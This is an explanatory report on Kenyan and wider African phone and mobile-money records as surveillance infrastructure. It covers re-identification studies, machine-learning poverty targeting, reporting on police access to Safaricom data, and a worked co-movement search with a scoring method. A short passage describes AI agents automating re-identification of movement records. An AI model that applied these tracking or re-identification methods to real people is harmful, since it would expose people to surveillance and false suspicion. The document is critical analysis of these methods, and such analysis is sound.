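# Mobile money and telecom data as AI surveillance infrastructure in African democracies

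## What phone and mobile-money records contain and who holds them

Mobile phone operators in Africa keep records of who their subscribers are, whom they call and text, and roughly where they were at the time. In Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and many other countries, the same companies also run mobile money, which lets customers hold accounts and make payments through a phone number without a bank account. Police forces, tax authorities and intelligence services can all use these records, and software can sort through millions of them far faster than a detective could. Journalists, lawyers and researchers have therefore asked whether ordinary telecom and payment systems are turning into surveillance infrastructure, and what part artificial intelligence (AI) plays. There is plenty of evidence that states obtain the records, but much less that police run machine learning on them.

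Kenya has the fullest public record, and most of it concerns Safaricom, the biggest mobile operator. Safaricom also runs M-Pesa, the country's dominant mobile-money service.

### One subscriber's day

Wanjiru, an invented subscriber, owns a hair salon in Nairobi. On a Monday she buys a Safaricom SIM card, registers it and opens an M-Pesa account on it. She phones her sister, texts a supplier and pays for lunch from her phone. In the evening she withdraws cash from an M-Pesa agent, one of the small shops that turn cash into electronic money and back. The records of these activities usually contain the fields below, though exact layouts differ between operators' systems.

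| What Wanjiru does | What the operator's systems store |
|---|---|
| Registers the SIM | Name, national ID number, other details from the ID card, phone number, SIM identity, date of registration |
| Phones her sister | Both numbers, start time, duration, SIM identity, handset identity, usually the mast |
| Texts a supplier | Both numbers, time, SIM identity, handset identity, usually the mast |
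| Pays KSh 300 to a café | Transaction code, time, amount, any fee, her name and number, the café's till number and business name, her remaining balance |
| Withdraws KSh 2,000 in cash | Transaction code, time, amount, fee, her name and number, the agent's number and outlet, her remaining balance |

Registering a SIM creates the subscriber record, which holds the identity details behind that SIM. *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (Sowon, Luhanga and colleagues, 2023), a study based on 72 interviews with mobile-money users, reports that most African countries require some proof of identity at registration. Kenya and Tanzania both require the national ID, and Tanzania also takes biometrics. Kenya also requires customers to show the ID card to the agent when they transact. The stated purpose of these checks is to limit fraud and money laundering.

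Each call or text produces a call data record, or CDR. Operators use CDRs to bill customers and to settle accounts with one another, and the records don't include what anyone said or wrote. For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) phoned 16 people in rural Togo to ask about phone data, and some assumed that the records included the content of their calls and texts. Leaving out the content protects people less than it might seem to, because the records can still show that someone called a clinic and then a lawyer.

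A call detail record (CDR) normally carries separate identifiers for the number, the SIM and the handset. *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigative journalist's paper on Kenya, lists them as the MSISDN (the phone number), the IMSI (the SIM card's serial code) and the IMEI (the phone's serial code). If Wanjiru puts a new SIM in her old phone, an investigator can still use the IMEI to connect her to her earlier calls. If she moves her SIM to a new phone, the investigator can use her number. To avoid being traced, she would have to replace both the SIM and the phone at once, and then avoid calling the people she used to call.

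A phone usually connects to a nearby mast, so a CDR that names the mast places the caller somewhere in the area it serves, which may be a few streets in central Nairobi and many kilometres in the rural north. CDRs record this cell-site location only for events such as calls. Live location comes from querying the network for a phone's current position. A switched-on phone stays in contact with the network so that calls can reach it, so Wanjiru's phone can be located even when she is only carrying it. Reporters and Safaricom disagree about how far Kenyan police have been able to use live tracking without a court order. Shabibi argues that both kinds of location are becoming more exact as operators add masts and newer network generations locate handsets more precisely.

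The mobile-money ledger records Wanjiru's lunch payment and her withdrawal. In a withdrawal, as Sowon and colleagues describe it, the customer or the agent starts the transaction, the customer's balance falls, the agent's stock of electronic money (the "float") rises, and the agent hands over the notes. The ledger records this as a transfer between two accounts, one of which belongs to a shop with a known address. The entry therefore places Wanjiru at a particular counter at a particular minute, often a more precise location than a phone mast can give.

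A mobile-money ledger entry shows that a customer was at an agent's location only if she and the agent followed the procedure. Interviewees told Sowon and colleagues about workarounds that changed where or how a transaction took place, and about agents who relied on knowing the customer instead of checking an ID. The researchers chose their 36 Kenyan interviewees for variety, so the study shows that these practices exist but not how common they are. They are still a reason to be careful with any analysis that treats a ledger entry as proof of where a customer was.

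### Why one phone number joins everything

Every entry in Wanjiru's day carries her phone number, which software can use to link her records. It can take the number from the payment ledger, look it up in the subscriber records to get her name and ID number, and look it up in the CDRs to get her contacts and movements. Payments between individuals also link one person's records to another's, because the sender enters the recipient's phone number as the account. If Wanjiru sends her sister money, the ledger entry includes her sister's number, which can be used to look up her sister's records too.

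The weak point of this join is the link between the number and a person. Sowon and colleagues found that rules tying SIMs to formal ID cause serious difficulty for people who have none, and that many of the workarounds they heard about began with this problem. Kahn and colleagues point to research on how often people in poorer countries share phones. For an investigator, a number identifies the SIM that made a call and is good but imperfect evidence of who held the phone.

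How much an investigator can get from a single company depends on how concentrated the market is, and Kenya's is unusually concentrated. Safaricom had 69.8% of SIM subscriptions and 88.8% of mobile-money subscriptions in June 2026, according to Techweez's *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 54 Million as M-Pesa Holds 88.8% Share* (2026). The Communications Authority of Kenya's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) reports that Kenyans spent 32.3 billion minutes on domestic mobile calls between January and March 2026, and that 19.4 billion of those minutes were calls between Safaricom customers. Safaricom therefore had the records of both parties for about 60% of domestic calling time, and it had them for about 87% of text messages.

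Sowon and colleagues report that agents also see the customer's ID, phone number and transaction amount, and that some users are reluctant to let them. The two regulators, the Communications Authority and the Central Bank, publish totals, which do not identify anyone.

### How many people, and why leaving is hard

Kenya had 88 million mobile subscriptions in June 2026, or 165 for every 100 residents, according to Techweez's *Mobile Subscriptions Rise to 88 Million as Mobile Penetration Hits 165%* (2026). It had 54 million mobile-money subscriptions, slightly more than its population. Both figures count subscriptions rather than people, since many adults have several SIMs and small children have none. The totals also depend heavily on how an account is defined. For March 2026, the Communications Authority reported 53.4 million active mobile-money subscriptions, while the Central Bank of Kenya's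 *Mobile Payments* lists 91.4 million registered accounts. The active figure is the better guide to how many accounts are producing new records. The registered figure includes dormant accounts, whose old records may still exist.

M-Pesa processed about 46.4 billion transactions worth KSh 41.7 trillion in its financial year, or around 127 million a day, according to The Star's *Kenya's mobile money hits 53.4 million accounts as agents, investments surge* (2026). That averages nearly 3.9 billion transactions of all types a month. By the Central Bank's count, customers of all mobile-money services made about 218 million cash deposits and withdrawals at agents in March 2026. The two sources may define a transaction differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that money usually changes hands electronically many times before it becomes cash again, with each transfer leaving a record that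 a cash payment would not.

People can take both the content and the contacts of their conversations out of an operator's CDRs by moving to an encrypted messaging app, although their phones still connect to masts. Shabibi's argument that nobody can opt out of this kind of surveillance without giving up digital public services, mobile banking and mobile life in general is therefore slightly too strong for calls and texts. People without bank accounts have no similar alternative for payments. Mobile money exists largely to serve them. It works on basic phones, the phone serves as the account, and Sowon and colleagues cite an estimate that agents reach 55 times as far as banks and 26 times as far as cash machines. Wanjiru could switch from M-Pesa to a smaller rival, but that would only change which company holds her records. She could insist on cash if her customers, landlord and relatives would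 accept it.

### Who may ask for the records in Kenya

Detectives of the Directorate of Criminal Investigations (DCI) seek records for criminal cases, the National Intelligence Service seeks them for state security, and courts can require them as evidence. The usual route is a court order. A detective applies to a magistrate, names the phone number and the period, explains why the investigation needs the records, and serves the order on the operator. At Safaricom, police and court requests go to the Law Enforcement Liaison Office, a unit staffed by police officers. Listening to calls is a more serious intrusion, and applications to do so under the terrorism and intelligence statutes go to the High Court.

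On paper, then, the police need a judicial officer's approval to get Wanjiru's records. How much that protects her depends on how precisely the law limits the request. International human rights law requires surveillance to be lawful, necessary, proportionate and subject to adequate safeguards. *Regulation of Digital Surveillance and the Impact on Civil Society in Africa* (Ilori, 2025), a report for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, applies these tests and concludes that the Kenya Information and Communications Act and the National Intelligence Service Act lack adequate safeguards for privacy. Data protection law places separate duties on the companies.

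### Three levels of analysis

Reports about "AI surveillance" of phone data often conflate activities that have very different requirements and can produce very different errors.

*Search and lookup* means retrieving what the records already contain, without inference. A detective enters Wanjiru's number and gets her calls for March, or enters a mast and an hour and gets every number that used the mast in that hour. The results may be decisive in court. Errors come from the records themselves, such as a SIM registered in someone else's name.

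*Link analysis* and *co-movement analysis* compute relationships that no single record shows. Link analysis maps the people connected to a target through calls, payments or shared places. For Wanjiru, the map would show direct contacts, then those people's contacts, with heavier lines for more frequent contact. Co-movement analysis looks for phones that travel with the target's phone. Each time the target's phone uses a mast, a simple version finds every other phone that used the same mast within, say, fifteen minutes, then ranks those phones by their total number of matches. Neither method needs machine learning, since both can be done by counting under rules that a person wrote.

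Counting matches can still mislead. Suppose an unrelated phone has a one-in-a-hundred chance of matching the target at any one place. If matches were independent, its chance of matching at three places would be one in a million, and a pool of a million phones would yield about one innocent match. The real number will be higher because matches are not independent. People who ride the same bus every morning match at every stop, and the program cannot distinguish them from accomplices.

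*Machine learning* can use these records to score people or predict things about them. Developers start with people for whom they already know the trait or outcome they want to predict, and compute features from those people's records, such as how often they call, how far they travel and how much they spend. An algorithm then finds the combination of features that best separates one group from another, and the developers apply the result to everyone else. Because the algorithm derives the rule from the data, the rule's errors depend on who was in the training group, and nobody may be able to explain an individual score.

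Togo's government used machine learning on mobile phone metadata to estimate who was poor enough to qualify for Novissi, a national cash-transfer programme launched during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kahn and colleagues report. Applicants registered using a basic phone with a SIM and a voter ID, and successful ones received the money immediately in a mobile-money account. Novissi is an example of an African state using predictive scoring of phone records to allocate aid, but it is not evidence that any has done so for policing. Shabibi writes that military analysis tools, "augmented by machine-learning algorithms", are passing into everyday police work, but a tool's capabilities are weak evidence that a given police force uses them. News stories can use the same phrase for systems that are deployed, prototyped, alleged or merely possible given the data.

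### Which countries count as democracies

"African democracies" here means Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and Malawi. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden and Freedom House, an American non-profit, publish the best-known ratings of democracy. V-Dem sorts countries into four types of regime, and Freedom House scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100.

| Country | V-Dem, 2026 edition | Freedom House, 2026 edition |
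|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Electoral democracy | Free |
| South Africa | Electoral democracy | Free (81) |
| Malawi | Electoral democracy, near the threshold | Free, raised from Partly Free |
| Kenya | Electoral democracy, near the threshold | Partly Free (49) |
| Nigeria | Electoral democracy, near the threshold | Partly Free |
| Tanzania (contrast only) | Electoral autocracy | Not Free |

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) defines an electoral democracy as one with free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protected civil liberties, and equality before the law. None of the five countries qualifies as a liberal democracy. This matters for surveillance because a court order is a safeguard only to the extent that the court is independent of the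 people requesting it.

V-Dem warns that Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria are "near the threshold", meaning the margin of error is wide enough that each might actually be an electoral autocracy. Nigeria moved into the democratic category only in this edition, according to Democracy Without Borders' summary of the changes. South Africa's rating fell between editions. Nation's *Democratic decline deepens as autocrats on the rise*, a column on the previous year's report, listed it as a liberal democracy. V-Dem recalculates earlier years with each release, so the lower rating need not reflect anything that happened in 2025.

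South Africa's score in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) has fallen 7 points since 2005. Kenya's fell from 51 to 49 in a single year. Freedom House's *Kenya* (2026) describes regular, competitive elections but names corruption and brutality by security forces as serious problems. Only Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi changed status during the year, so Ghana and Nigeria kept theirs. Freedom House raised Malawi to Free after an election in which the sitting president accepted defeat, but V-Dem, which had it safely among the electoral democracies a year earlier, now puts it near the threshold for that category.

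Tanzania falls outside the group on both ratings. Its Freedom House score fell 7 points in 2025, after an election that excluded opposition candidates and violence against protesters that killed at least 1,000 people. It is useful only for contrast, as a neighbour with similar mobile-money services but stricter SIM registration and far weaker political checks on the state.

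## Experiments on what analysis can extract from the records

Researchers have tested many of these methods on real phone and payment records, mostly on pseudonymised copies, in which the operator has replaced each phone number with an arbitrary code that stays the same throughout. A Kenyan detective with a court order does not need to work out who a code belongs to, because the operator can supply the subscriber's name. Re-identification matters when records leave the operator without names, for example when they go to researchers, a statistics office or a software supplier. It could also help an investigator whose suspect uses a SIM registered to someone else.

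### Four places and four times

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) analysed fifteen months of location records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave a person's position to the nearest mast and the time to the nearest hour. Four such points were enough to distinguish 95% of people from everyone else in the data. Making the records coarser protected people only a little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Records ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths as many people unique.

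Payment records are just as revealing. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) analysed three months of credit card transactions by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in an unnamed OECD country. In its example, a man called Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one cardholder paid at both places on those days, that cardholder is Scott, and anyone holding the data can see the rest of his purchases. Researchers call the share of people who can be singled out from a given number of known purchases, each identified by shop and day, the *unicity* of a dataset. With four purchases it was 90%, and knowing the approximate price of each purchase raised unicity by 22% on average.

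The researchers then made the card data much coarser, grouping purchases into fifteen-day windows, clusters of 350 shops and rough price bands. Four points then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten points still singled out more than 80%. An M-Pesa entry is much more precise than even the original card data, which gave only the day of each purchase. M-Pesa customers are probably at least as easy to single out as the cardholders, although someone who makes two payments a month leaves few points to match.

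Safaricom has far more customers than either dataset, and in a larger dataset somebody else is more likely to have been in the same four places. Khaled El Emam, a privacy researcher, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this by measuring unicity in increasingly large samples from a million people's CDRs. With three points, unicity fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. El Emam's method assumes that each person is either unique or matches exactly one other person in the data. From a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%.

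For whole countries they had to rely on a model. It estimates four-point unicity at 93% among 60 million people, a population close to the 61 million or so subscriptions that Safaricom's market share implies. They also proved a lower bound of 22% with four points and 87% with five. The proof assumes that people move independently, which is not quite true of couples and workmates. The model takes its mast network and calling habits from a single dataset, so the researchers varied the habits to test their effect. For 20 million people, the four-point estimates averaged 88%, and the lowest was 43%.

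These percentages measure how distinctive the records are, not how often an investigator would succeed. The experiments draw the known points from the dataset itself, so the points always match a record. In practice, a witness may misremember the hour, or a photograph may show someone at a moment when their phone made no call and so left no CDR. On the other hand, the experiments pick points at random, while an investigator could look for unusual ones.

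The French operator Orange and its subsidiaries gave selected researchers large samples of phone records from Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal for the Data for Development (D4D) challenges. Sharad and Danezis later examined D4D data and found the anonymisation inadequate, according to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*.

### Recognising people by their calling habits

Calling habits can identify people even in records with no locations. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) studied 35 weeks of records from 43,606 subscribers of one operator. Each record contained a code for each party, the time, the direction, whether it was a call or a text, and the length of any call.

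The researchers used a neural network to turn each person's week of records into a profile, a list of numbers summarising habits such as how many people the person contacts and how calls divide among them. They trained the network to produce more similar profiles for two weeks from the same person than for weeks from different people. An attacker who has one week of a target's records can look for the nearest profile in an older dataset that contains no names. The two datasets can use completely different codes for the target and all the contacts, because the method compares only habits.

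When the attack used only the target's own calls and texts, the nearest profile belonged to the right person 15% of the time. Adding the calls and texts of the target's contacts raised this to 52%, and the right person was among the ten nearest profiles 77% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. After twenty weeks, the 52% success rate had fallen to 24%. The researchers also rebuilt an attack from 2014 and ran it on the same data, where it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Adding their behavioural measures raised that to 8.3%, so most of the improvement came from the neural network.

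Police would be most interested in tracing a suspect who throws away both SIM and handset. An investigator could in principle compare the habits of newly active numbers with those of the old one, and Creţu and colleagues name law enforcement agencies as possible users of their attack. But the subscribers they studied were not hiding from anyone. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, when routines changed, and a fugitive's routine changes far more. Every target was also certain to be in the dataset, which an investigator cannot assume.

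### Newer attacks and AI agents

As a defence against re-identification, some publishers of location data remove customer codes, so the dataset lists trips without showing which belong to the same person. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) presents a method for grouping the trips by person again. After this grouping, four random points were enough to re-identify a significant share of people's trips in GPS data from Berlin and Beijing.

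Shifting the coordinates and dates did not protect a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) recovered the real map and calendar from patterns in the data, and found that many people had a unique pairing of home and workplace. Other systems publish an enlarged region instead of an exact position. The attack in *Learning to Attack* (2025) narrows that region by using the order of a person's movements.

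The timing of activity alone may be enough to link a person's records. In *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains*, Somin, Erhardt and colleagues (2025) match accounts on different platforms by their bursts of activity, and the method still works after long periods and with some data missing. CDRs and payment ledgers both record the time of every event. These experiments are still far from a test on Kenyan phone records, though. Satellite positions are much more precise than mast areas, so the Berlin and Beijing results may overstate what an attacker could do with CDRs.

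*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) treats AI agents as a scalable threat to the privacy of individual movement records. An agent is a language model that plans a task, searches for information and runs tools by itself. The argument is plausible because the laborious part of re-identification used to be finding the four known points, which meant going through a target's posts, photographs and check-ins by hand. An agent could do this for thousands of targets at little cost.

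An agent would have a different use inside an operator or a police unit, which can already look up names. It could turn a detective's question into database queries and summarise the answers, so the detective would no longer need an analyst who knows the systems. Current models can do this kind of work, but for African police forces it is so far only a possibility.

### Predicting wealth and spending

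The strongest African evidence for machine learning on CDRs comes from research on poverty. In *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) surveyed 856 subscribers of Rwanda's largest operator by phone about their housing and possessions and, with their consent, linked the answers to their phone records. Software generated several thousand measures from each person's records, covering call volume and timing, the shape of the person's network and their travel. A statistical procedure then discarded the measures that did not help predict wealth.

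Among respondents not used to train the model, predicted and surveyed wealth had a correlation of 0.68, so the predictions accounted for a little under half of the variation. The researchers also predicted whether people had particular possessions and scored the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random person who has a trait above a random person who lacks it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.88 for owning a fridge, 0.85 for having electricity and 0.67 for owning a motorcycle.

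The researchers then applied the wealth model to 1.5 million other subscribers. Its predictions, averaged by district, had a correlation of 0.92 with a government survey of 12,792 households. Individual errors tend to cancel out in an average, so a model can map poverty well and still be badly wrong about one household. The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, while a national household survey typically costs over $1 million and takes at least a year.

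Togo's Novissi programme used predictions about individuals to decide who received money. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, designed and evaluated the method for its rural phase, which covered the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts). They trained a model on a survey of 8,915 subscribers and used it to rank everyone else by estimated poverty. The programme had money for 29% of people in those areas.

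The model that Aiken and colleagues tested in Togo missed 53% of the poorest 29%, while the other methods open to the government missed between 59% and 78%. Those methods included paying everyone in the poorest areas, choosing by occupation, and ranking people by how little they spent on their phones. Using a full register of households would have missed fewer, but Togo didn't have one. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not systematically exclude women or particular ethnic groups by mistake, although its accuracy differed slightly between groups.

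Among published experiments, *Mobile Money* (Centellegher, Miritello and colleagues, 2018) uses the data closest to the M-Pesa records that worry Kenyans. Five of its six authors were affiliated with Vodafone, and its purpose was marketing. It used CDRs for 100,000 customers in an unnamed African country, covering more than 140 million events over three months. It also used about 27 million M-Pesa transactions from a later three-month period, made by 1.2 million customers, including the first 100,000. The operator had used the same code for each customer in both datasets, so they were easy to join. Each payment record included the sender, recipient, type, amount and time, plus the mast that carried the transaction's text message, so payment records can also contain cell-site location.

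The researchers used the joined data to infer where people lived, from the mast each phone used most between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., and where they worked, from its daytime mast. They built 77 measures of behaviour and tried to predict who would use M-Pesa three months later. The best model reached an AUC of 0.69. Of the customers it flagged as future users, 37% went on to use M-Pesa, compared with 24% of all customers. The models were worse at telling the top quarter of spenders from the bottom quarter (AUC 0.62), and worse still when all customers were split at the median (0.58). Although the data were very rich, these predictions were weak, and the joined records revealed far more about each customer than the models did.

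Reusing a finished model in another country is riskier than repeating the method there with a new local survey. Blumenstock (2018) supports repeating the method, having found that a simplified version of the Rwandan one also worked well in a second, very different economy, among 1,234 people. Khan and Blumenstock compared three developing countries and found no common set of calling habits that consistently predicted who would adopt mobile money. Centellegher and colleagues cite that comparison and are cautious about applying their own findings elsewhere. Models also become less accurate over time. When the Togolese model or its phone data were about 18 months old, precision dropped by 10% to 14%, which eliminated nearly all of the advantage over choosing by area.

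### How link analysis and a co-movement search work

A link-analysis map grows quickly with each added layer of contacts. In one week of Creţu and colleagues' data, an average subscriber had about 17 people within two layers and about 120 within three. American intelligence agencies could obtain three layers of a suspect's contacts until the USA Freedom Act of 2015 cut this to two.

An analyst also has to remove hubs, such as supermarket tills, M-Pesa agents and customer-care lines. Thousands of unrelated people use the same ones, so a map that keeps those links soon connects almost everybody. Payments between individuals are more informative, and they may reveal contacts that calls miss. In the M-Pesa study, 63% of calls stayed within one district, while 72.5% of person-to-person payments crossed into another, but that comparison is based on only 320 payments.

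A co-movement search can distinguish between phones better than a plain count of matches. Suppose police have identified the phone of a man who travelled by bus from Nairobi to a village near Eldoret. An analyst might proceed as follows.

1. List the place and time of each of the target's CDRs for the day.
2. Set a tolerance, such as fifteen minutes either side. Two phones in one vehicle can connect to different masts, so the analyst may include neighbouring masts too.
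3. Retrieve every other phone that used those masts in those windows.
4. Give each match a score that is higher when fewer phones were there, and add up the scores for each phone.
5. Compare the highest-scoring phones with their own normal routines and with the target's other journeys.

A simple score for step 4 is the logarithm of N/n, where N is the operator's number of customers and n is the number of phones in the window. For an operator with 45 million customers, the target's day might look like this, using invented figures.

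| Where and when the target's phone made a record | Other phones in the window | Score for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi bus station, 07:10 | 4,500 | 4.0 |
| Naivasha, 09:05 | 450 | 5.0 |
| Nakuru, 10:40 | 1,500 | 4.5 |
| Village mast, 14:20 | 45 | 6.0 |
| Village mast, 22:15 | 14 | 6.5 |

A passenger who stays on the bus to Nakuru and uses her phone at each stop scores 13.5, and a villager who was at home all day scores 12.5. An accomplice who travelled with the target but did not use his phone in Nakuru scores 21.5. But a villager who happened to come home on the same bus can match at all five points and score 26, which would put an innocent woman at the top of the list if the analyst skipped step 5. That step is meant to rule her out. Her phone uses the village mast every evening and doesn't appear on the target's other journeys.

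Research on unicity explains why the method works. If four points single out most people, two phones will rarely share four points by chance. When two phones do share four points, there is usually a reason, though often an innocent one. The method misses any accomplice whose phone stayed silent all day. Reporters in Kenya have described a prototype called "Find my Friends" that draws on similar records.

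### Searching everyone and searching from one target

Suppose police want software to score every customer of a mobile operator and flag likely suspects. The operator has 45 million customers, and police are seeking 1,000 of them. The software flags 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other customers, which makes it far more accurate than anything in the experiments above.

- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
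- Wrong flags: 44,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 45,000
- Precision: 990 ÷ (990 + 45,000) ≈ 2%

About 49 in every 50 people flagged would be the wrong people, even though a flagged customer is nearly 1,000 times more likely to be wanted than a customer chosen at random. Wanted people are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces many false flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 45,000.

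Published accuracy figures can obscure this problem. In one test, Creţu and colleagues' model judged whether two records came from the same person. It detected 99% of true pairs at a false positive rate of 5%. Among 43,606 subscribers, that rate would produce about 2,200 false matches for each target.

The numbers change if the search starts from a known target. If link analysis and co-movement produce a pool of 2,000 phones with some connection to the target, and five belong to accomplices, the same software flags roughly all five and about two others.

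| Search | People searched | People sought | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 45 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 45,000 | 2% |
| From one target | 2,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| From one target, harder to separate | 2,000 | 5 | 1% | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| From a target who acted alone | 2,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The software is identical in the first two rows, but precision rises in the second because the police's prior evidence about the target has made accomplices more than 100 times as common in the pool. The third row is probably more realistic than the second, since the people around a suspect are his relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who look much more like accomplices than random customers do. In the last row every flag is wrong, and the detective could not tell this from the output.

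A targeted search is therefore much easier to justify statistically than a search of the whole network, if the evidence against the first target is sound. If he is the wrong man, the search still produces a ranked list of his associates. A targeted search also covers the records of many people whom nobody suspects. In the bus example, step 3 alone retrieved about 6,500 phones.

### Aid, fraud and the distance to policing

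The same arithmetic gives aid programmes much better precision. Poor people are common in poor districts, so Togo's model did not have to find one person in 45,000. Its AUC was a modest 0.70, yet 47% of the people it selected were among the poorest 29%, a precision more than twenty times that of the hypothetical police software. Its mistakes were also less dangerous. They could deny a family payments of about $10 every two weeks, which is serious for a poor household, but the alternatives available at the time would have left out more of the poorest.

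Togo had no household register and no time to build one during the crisis. Aiken and colleagues recommend phone data as a supplement to traditional surveys, particularly in emergencies, but acknowledge that it leaves some people out. Only a third of women in rural Togo owned a phone in 2018–2019, and 27% of later registrations had no matching phone history. Villagers interviewed by Kahn and colleagues worried more about shame and jealousy among neighbours than about state surveillance.

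Fraud detection is also a justifiable use of these records, and de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues list it among the established uses of financial data. An operator looking for stolen accounts protects the same customers whose records it scans. It usually learns quickly whether an alert was right, because the customer confirms or disputes the payment, and it can use the answer to improve the system. A false alarm may delay a payment and lead to a phone call. But a good fraud system needs long, linked histories of every customer, and a co-movement or link search can run on the same histories.

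None of the experiments tested a police system. Operators gave the researchers orderly samples, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count their mistakes. Police would lose most of these advantages. A police force would have to train a suspect-scoring model on past arrests or convictions, which reflect whom officers chose to investigate as well as who committed crimes. It would then learn little about the accuracy of the model's flags, because officers would investigate the people it flagged and seldom look at anyone else.

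## Reporters' interviews and vendor statements on police access at Safaricom

Most of what the public knows about how Kenyan police search phone records comes from interviews. The central work is an October 2024 investigation in the newspaper Nation by the independent journalists Namir Shabibi and Claire Lauterbach. They concluded that security agencies had almost unrestricted access to Safaricom customers' call records for years. They also reported that a little-known British software company, Neural Technologies, had built the system that made this possible.

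The reporters named two of their interviewees. Jeff Cheatham was a project manager at Neural Technologies when it worked on the system, and Adrian Harris is a former director of new products there. The reporters also interviewed unnamed civilian employees of Safaricom and unnamed current and former police officers, and read court files in which Safaricom's records were evidence. Cheatham and Harris are the stronger witnesses on what the software could do, and neither had an obvious reason to make Neural Technologies look bad, but they were poorly placed to see how Kenyan officers used it from day to day. The officers and Safaricom employees did see that, but readers cannot tell how many of them there were or whether they described the same events.

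Every case the reporters examined involved a Safaricom number. They also report that all Kenyan operators routinely give call records to police, but they offer much less evidence about the other companies.

### From fraud system to search tool

Safaricom and its critics agree that the company brought in Neural Technologies in 2012. The vendor's fraud management system has scanned Safaricom's records ever since, but the two sides disagree about what else it was for.

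Fraud software needs the record of each call soon after the call ends so that it can detect patterns such as a newly registered SIM calling expensive foreign numbers. The customer histories it keeps are therefore current and quick to search, which also makes them useful to detectives. Without such a system, an employee has to extract the records from billing databases or archives, which is slow but means that somebody reads the request.

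Cheatham told Nation that Safaricom spotted the overlap and reasoned that, since the fraud system "has all the call record details anyway", law enforcement might as well search it remotely and automatically. The two companies then reworked Safaricom's databases so that police searches were free and returned results almost at once. Safaricom insiders told the reporters that the motive was simply to offer the agencies an easier service, and that weak safeguards made approval by Safaricom staff a formality. Police procedure requires a court order and a written request, approved by a superior, that cites the case's number in the station's occurrence book. But officers and Safaricom employees said that police could readily get records without any formal process.

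*Track, Capture, Kill* (2017), an earlier investigation by Privacy International, describes a very similar arrangement. It drew on interviews with or testimony from 57 people, 32 of them serving or recently departed police, military or intelligence officers. They described about ten detectives working on one floor of Safaricom's offices. The detectives put requests into a queue, and an interface returned results from a database that combined call records, SIM registration and mobile money. This is the most direct description on record of police reaching M-Pesa data through the same tool as call data. Privacy International does not name Neural Technologies, but it is reasonable to infer that its sources and Cheatham were describing the same system.

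Privacy International's sources also described how police could search data without a court order and the courts might never see a record of it. Officially, an investigator needed a letter signed by a superior, and the letter often only had to name a category of crime. In urgent cases a phone call between superiors was enough, one anti-terrorism officer said, and the data arrived within minutes. Safaricom denied this. Another anti-terrorism investigator said that the detective posted at Safaricom would hand over data for an investigation, and that formalities mattered later: "When you take someone to court, you have to make it proper now." If he is right, every case file that reaches a judge could contain a valid order even though earlier searches had none, and Safaricom could show complete paperwork.

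Neural Technologies was also developing a browser-based portal that would let officers in the field search Safaricom's call records, an idea that Cheatham said would "never fly" in Britain or the United States. Nation's reporters conclude that field access lets security agencies follow phones anywhere in the country in real time, which goes further than their evidence. They describe the portal only as under development, and its call records would show where a phone was when it last made a call or sent a text, which may have been hours ago.

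Neural Technologies, which supplied M-Pesa's fraud monitoring software, said in an award announcement that it and Safaricom had extended the monitoring to money laundering in 2014. It cited stricter global regulation and Safaricom's wish to uncover groups using the platform to fund terrorism and organised crime. Vendors often exaggerate how well their products work, but this one had little reason to invent the purpose. The software was therefore used to look for groups of security interest as well as stolen accounts. Safaricom ran that analysis itself, as payment companies in many countries must, and the announcement is not evidence that police could run it.

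### The "Find my Friends" prototype

By 2016 Neural Technologies was thinking about tools that would do more than look up records. It told the reporters that it was "considering solutions" for Kenyan police who wanted to use telecom data to map and shut down criminal networks. In February 2018 it had a prototype, which Harris jokingly called "Find my Friends".

An officer would start with one person's phone number. The tool would estimate that person's movements from the masts the phone had used and draw them on a map. It would then search Safaricom's dataset for other people whose phones had moved in the same way, and propose them as possible associates of the target. This is a co-movement search, like the one for the bus journey from Nairobi. Nation does not report how the software scored matches, whether it checked them against each phone's normal routine, or its error rate.

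Harris defended the design, saying "We're not actively looking for you," because the tool only examined data the system had already captured and would go on capturing. Haron Ndubi, a Kenyan human rights lawyer, objected that checking on everyone treats everyone as a suspect. Harris is right that no officer would be watching a particular customer until the software flagged her, but Ndubi's objection is stronger because she could come under suspicion merely for having been near the wrong phone. A magistrate who authorised a search on one number would not be asked to consider the thousands of other people whose movements the software compared with it.

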